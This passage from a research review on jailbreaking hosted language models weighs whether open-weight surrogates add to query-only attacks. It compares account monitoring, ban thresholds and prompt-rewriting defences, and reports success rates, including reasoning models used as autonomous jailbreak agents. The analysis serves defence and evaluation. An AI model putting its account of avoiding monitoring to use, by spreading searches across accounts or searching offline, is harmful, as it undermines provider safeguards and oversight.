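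Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack after switching IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. This is the most direct evidence that a jailbreak search can be detected even when the attacker changes accounts. However, Brown and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate for jailbreaks, and six people may reuse their ideas more than a larger group of unconnected attackers.

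Research on model extraction, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another one, gives a better idea of the problem at scale. Khilar hid campaigns of 50 accounts in real chat traffic, with each account sending about as many queries as an ordinary user. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted together caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none.

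The campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector caught them reliably without too many false alarms. The monitor also raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when a harmless group of 3 or 10 accounts worked through a standard set of maths questions, as a company might to evaluate a model.

Jailbreak searches may be easier to detect than extraction, because they also produce refusals and classifier flags. But safety researchers who test a model would produce the same pattern. Links between accounts could help providers detect rare campaigns. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method could find nearly all the others in a test that assumed the monitor knew the campaign's size.

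### Changing the defence after a refusal

A provider can also use past prompts to make the next attempt harder, without identifying the attacker. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) puts a small model in front of the target to rewrite incoming prompts. Training rewards the small model for rewriting harmful prompts so that the target refuses them, and harmless ones so that the target answers them well. Whenever the target refuses a prompt, the defense treats that prompt as harmful and updates the small model so that the target is more likely to refuse similar prompts.

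Even without these updates, the rewriting model reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 69% to 43% and TAP's from 62% to 41%, as measured by Llama Guard. The success rate of AutoDAN, the genetic search, fell from 67% to 40% without updates and to 23% with them.

The updates could reinforce mistakes, because the program also treats wrongly refused harmless prompts as harmful. To limit this, the researchers mix in earlier harmless examples and keep the rewriting model close to its original state. They report that answers to harmless prompts improved overall.

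### What providers do now

Providers investigate activity across sessions. Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic report on attackers who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against 30 targets. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic uncovered it by combining evidence from separate sessions. Combining evidence this way is slower than blocking a search while it is under way.

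In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), announced an automated attack that had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Davies and colleagues, who developed the attack, report that its search triggers many flags. They recommend "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, alongside classifiers that check one exchange at a time. UK AISI also advises providers to use several layers of defence, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added measures against this attack.

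### Which attacks suffer most

Account limits and stateful detection work best against attacks that need many similar queries. In the flag-limit model with s = 1%, f = 50% and a ban at the tenth flag, an account lasts about 18 calls on average. Best-of-N and the logprob search usually need far more calls than that, and their prompts are also the most alike.

PAIR and TAP are harder to detect because they use fewer queries and reword the request more thoroughly. A monitor that compares the meaning of prompts could still link them, since prompts from the same attack share a goal.

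ReNeLLM and the fixed-template attacks can succeed within a few calls, so they leave little history for any one request. But when an attacker reuses a template or a universal jailbreak on many requests, the same text keeps appearing with different harmful questions, which gives the provider a pattern to look for.

A transfer attack may send the target only one prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their image detector can't catch such an attack, because there is no sequence of queries to find. The provider then depends on the model's refusal training and on classifiers that check each query separately.

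### Did published attacks face these controls?

UK AISI ran its tests from accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would get a standard account closed. Its results therefore show that the classifiers can fail, but not that an ordinary customer could complete the same search.

Other studies sent enough harmful requests to attract attention. Franco and FAR.AI each made tens of thousands of attempts per model. Both finished, so any action against their accounts did not stop them. They may have had permission, used several accounts or faced only weak enforcement, but we can't tell which from the success rates.

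A test of ReCode on Claude Sonnet 4.6 by He and colleagues roughly shows how much difference a ban could make. The test took at least 1,380 calls, and the interface marked about 40% of them, or at least 550, as filtered. If each filtered call had counted as a flag and Anthropic had closed each account at its tenth flag, the researchers would have needed at least 55 accounts to finish the test.

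## Do open weights still help once query-only attacks work?

An open-weight surrogate helps an attacker only if it achieves something that queries alone would not. The measure is a difference between two success rates on the same target, with the same requests, judge and number of target calls:

gain at B calls = ASR@B with a surrogate − ASR@B without one

This gain depends on which requests the transferred prompts succeed on, so a high transfer rate doesn't show that it is large. Suppose a query-only search succeeds on 70 of 100 requests, and prompts computed on a surrogate succeed on 60. Adding those prompts gains nothing if all 60 requests are among the 70, and gains 30 if the 60 include every request the search missed. A surrogate with a transfer rate of only 10% could add more than one with 60% if its ten successes were all on requests the search missed.

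The gain also depends on the query budget. A surrogate that improves the first prompt can make a large difference at one query and none at 100, because by then a search without the surrogate may do just as well.

### The closest measurement so far

Nobody has run the matched test on current hosted models, but Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close in *RedDarwin*. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and had a coding agent revise and combine them, testing each new version on four development models. The agent kept a version only if it beat the programs it came from or resembled, which left 65 new programs.

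Coding agents then used the collection of programs against other models, and could adapt the programs to the target's replies, with at most ten target calls per request. On 50 requests from StrongREJECT, another standard set of requests, an agent running Kimi K3 succeeded on 100% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Those rates alone don't reveal the gain, but Ma and colleagues repeated the Gemini test on 20 requests with parts of the collection removed:

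| What the agent could use | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack programs | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| The 47 published methods | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| The published methods and the new ones | 45% | 60% | 75% |

Developing attacks on other models raised the success rate by 35 percentage points with one call to the target and by 25 points with ten. These are differences of seven and five requests, so the second could be due to chance. The published methods, which need no surrogate model, account for half of the improvement at ten calls.

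One of the development models, GPT-5.6 Luna, is hosted, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of open weights. Luna belongs to the same family as Sol, and Ma and colleagues suggest that shared weaknesses may partly explain the 100% on Sol. The agent also learned only from the development models' outputs, so it could have done the same work on hosted models. Open-weight models mainly let an attacker do this work in private. Testing each of 72 candidate programs once on 50 requests and four models takes 14,400 attack runs, not counting any repeated tests during refinement.

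### Why a surrogate might add little

An open-weight surrogate can add little where query-only attacks already succeed, because the gain can't exceed the share of requests on which those attacks fail. In tests by He and colleagues, ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.7% of requests to five older models within 100 calls, so a surrogate could have raised the success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points.

But query-only attacks fail much more often against the best-defended targets, so open weights could help more there. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the JSB attack of Tan and colleagues still failed on 69% of requests after 40 calls. An open-weight surrogate might help with some of those requests, although the target's safety training and filters could also stop the surrogate's prompts.

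Computed suffixes rarely transfer to recent hosted models, which is another reason to doubt that open weights still help. The best reply is that a surrogate can be useful even if most of its prompts fail, provided it ranks them better than chance. TriageFuzz, by Chen and colleagues, needed far fewer calls than competing methods on an open-weight target, but no experiment removed its surrogate completely, so the surrogate's full contribution is unknown.

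Scores on development models can also rank attack programs in the wrong order for the target. In RedDarwin, one program averaged 96.5% success on the development models but succeeded on only 12% of requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another averaged 78% in development and reached 84% on Gemini.

Hosted systems also run safeguard classifiers that no open-weight model reproduces, so a prompt that works on a surrogate may still get blocked. However, attackers can build imitation safeguards. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, protected Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, with one classifier for prompts and another for responses. They tested it with ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously dangerous requests:

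| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| Persuasion, not adapted to the classifiers | 0% |
| Computed on a stand-in system with its own classifiers | 33% |
| Adapted through queries to the protected system | 71% |

The stand-in was clearly useful, since the persuasion attack never succeeded, even with up to 40 attempts per request. The difference between 33% and 71% doesn't measure the gain at equal query budgets, because the adapted attack made many more calls to the protected system. It also had feedback on which component had blocked each prompt. The classifiers in these tests were open-weight models, and a provider's private classifiers may be harder to imitate.

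### Do gradients beat search when the attacker has the weights?

If gradients add little even when they come from the target itself, a surrogate's gradients should usually add less. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared attacks on ten open-weight models, with full access to each:

| Attack | Main signal from the target | Average of ten models | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
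|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Token probabilities | 89% | 82% | 97% |
| GCG | Gradients | 28% | 36% | 10% |
| PAIR | Text | 13% | 4% | 4% |

The order stayed the same when the researchers required every prompt to pass a filter for improbable word pairs. The average fell to 82% for random search and 24% for GCG, and stayed at 13% for PAIR.

Random search had the advantage of a hand-written template around the request, which GCG lacked. The template can't explain all of the difference, because it failed on every request to Llama 2 when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it alone. But the table doesn't include a version of GCG with the same template, so it doesn't isolate the value of gradients. It does show that an attacker with the weights can succeed without gradients. PAIR's low success rate suggests that access to token probabilities can be valuable, and many leading hosted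 models no longer provide them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *The Attacker Moves Second* after attacking 12 published defences. They call current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They tried a gradient-based attack on only one defence, where GCG succeeded 96% of the time and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. Both rates are too close to 100% to show which method is stronger.

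Open weights can still help in ways other than providing gradients. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model using a judge's scores of the target's responses. This fails when the target refuses everything, because every prompt scores zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from.

With the target's weights, the researchers could make the early stages easier. They fine-tuned a copy of the target to stop refusing, then restored its refusals in small steps. At each step, the practice target's weights were

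W = W₀ + α × ΔW

where W₀ is the original weights and ΔW is the change that removes refusals. Training starts at α = 1. Each time the attacker model's average score reaches a threshold, α falls, until the attacker model faces the original target at α = 0.

They compared this curriculum with training on the original target's responses alone, and with PRBO, an earlier method that estimates how likely the original is to give the weakened copy's responses. The table shows how often a single prompt succeeded on 39 kinds of request that the attacker model had not seen in training.

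| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Original target's responses only | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum of weakened copies | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Having the weights therefore added up to 53 points on Gemma but only about six on GPT-oss. The weights mattered more when the researchers trained a separate attacker model for each of several very hard requests. Training on the original target alone ever worked in only one of 12 combinations of target and request. The curriculum had some success in all 12, with average success rates from below 1% to 61%.

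These benefits come from having the target's own weights, so a provider gains some protection by hosting its model and withholding the weights. An attacker could run the same training on a surrogate, but the resulting prompts would still have to transfer to the target.

### Why a surrogate might still help

A surrogate's clearest advantage is that the provider can't see the search. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a transfer attack needs few queries to the target, so monitoring is less likely to catch it. But the finished prompt still has to get past the target's classifiers.

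Searching offline also reduces calls to the target, although this matters less when a query-only attack needs only a few. It may not save money, since running the surrogate cost more than it saved in the PAL experiment on Llama 2.

An attacker with enough computing power can test as many candidates offline as they like. But the original GCG experiments showed that more testing doesn't always improve transfer.

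Private access to models also lets AI agents develop new attack methods through thousands of trials. In *Claudini*, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 designed suffix-search algorithms about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did, with losses of 0.24 and 0.26 respectively on new test cases. An attacker could therefore run both the agent and its practice targets on private computers. In another run, Claude started with only GCG, found a published way to speed up the search, and downloaded a small Qwen model to use as a surrogate, although it already had full access to the target. A surrogate can therefore save computation as well as queries.

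Claudini's algorithms need the target's gradients, and Claudini says the algorithms are not "a step change in jailbreak strength". RedDarwin's agent developed gradient-free methods and used them successfully on hosted models. Automated research may therefore strengthen query-only attacks at least as much as attacks that depend on a surrogate's gradients.

### Open-weight models that write the prompts

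Open-weight models are also useful for writing jailbreaks, and they don't need to resemble the target to do this. Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing. Panfilov and colleagues did this with about 1,500 harmful examples. For the tests on Claude in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco ran uncensored open-weight models locally so that the attacker model's refusals would not affect the results.

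A downloaded open-weight model may refuse to write attack prompts. Burzyński and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B often refused until they fine-tuned it lightly. Some attacker models trained with PRBO on a single request still refused at the end of training.

An attacker who controls the attacker model's weights can also train it during an attack. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker model separately for each harmful request, using only responses sampled from the target and no surrogate model. With 120 samples, the average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for a Best-of-N baseline.

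Some hosted models can also act as the attacker. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine target models in conversations of up to ten turns. The table shows the share of 70 harmful requests for which each attacker got an answer with the maximum harm score.

| Attacker model | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
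| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Hosted | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hosted | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open-weight | 13% |

Qwen often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak, so using an open-weight attacker did not guarantee success. Claude 4 Sonnet was the hardest target, giving an answer with the highest harm score on only 2.86% of requests.

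Nasr and colleagues used the hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro to write prompts for their search attack, and Ma and colleagues tested an agent running the hosted Grok 4.6. With no attack programs, the Grok agent succeeded on 30% of requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash within ten calls, and the Kimi K3 agent succeeded on 25%. With the full collection of attack programs, the Grok agent reached 50% and the Kimi agent 75%.

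These tests show that an attacker doesn't need open weights to get a capable attacker model. But a hosted model may start refusing after an update, and its provider can see the harmful goal in the instructions, so the attacker has to avoid detection by two providers instead of one.

### How the answer depends on the target

The value of a surrogate depends on how well the provider defends the target and whether it limits the search:

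| Target | Likely gain from a surrogate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly guarded | Very small after a few calls | Data on query-only success, mostly from older or open-weight models |
| Well guarded, accounts not monitored | Fewer calls, with an uncertain effect on final success | Data on query-only success, inference about the gain |
| Well guarded, accounts strictly monitored | Potentially large, if the attack transfers | Inference |

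A surrogate may still help an attacker who can call a weakly guarded model only once. But ReNeLLM's average success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 40.4% with one call to 83.8% with five, so after a few attempts most of the gain a surrogate could offer is gone.

UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers fits the second case because the accounts it used were exempt from bans. A surrogate might have reduced the number of calls, but the attack succeeded without one.

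Strict monitoring changes the value of each call. Take the earlier example of flag limits, in which each prompt has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of drawing a flag, and suppose that a surrogate raises the chance of success to 5% without changing the chance of a flag. The attacker's chances are then:

| Limit on the search | Without a surrogate | With a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 calls, no bans | 99% | Almost 100% |
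| Account closes at the third flag | 6% | 25% |
| Account closes at the first flag | 2% | 9% |

The same fivefold improvement adds less than one point when the attacker can make 500 calls, but 19 points when the account closes at the third flag. RedDarwin provides some indirect evidence of a benefit early in the search, because its new programs made the most difference at the first call. That test did not measure the effect of bans, and some of the development took place on a hosted model.

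The 5% is an assumption, and it is least certain for well-guarded models because computed suffixes rarely transfer to them. If the surrogate doesn't raise the chance of success, the gain is zero however strict the monitoring is. An attacker who can easily get new accounts also has much less need for a surrogate, because a ban doesn't end the search.
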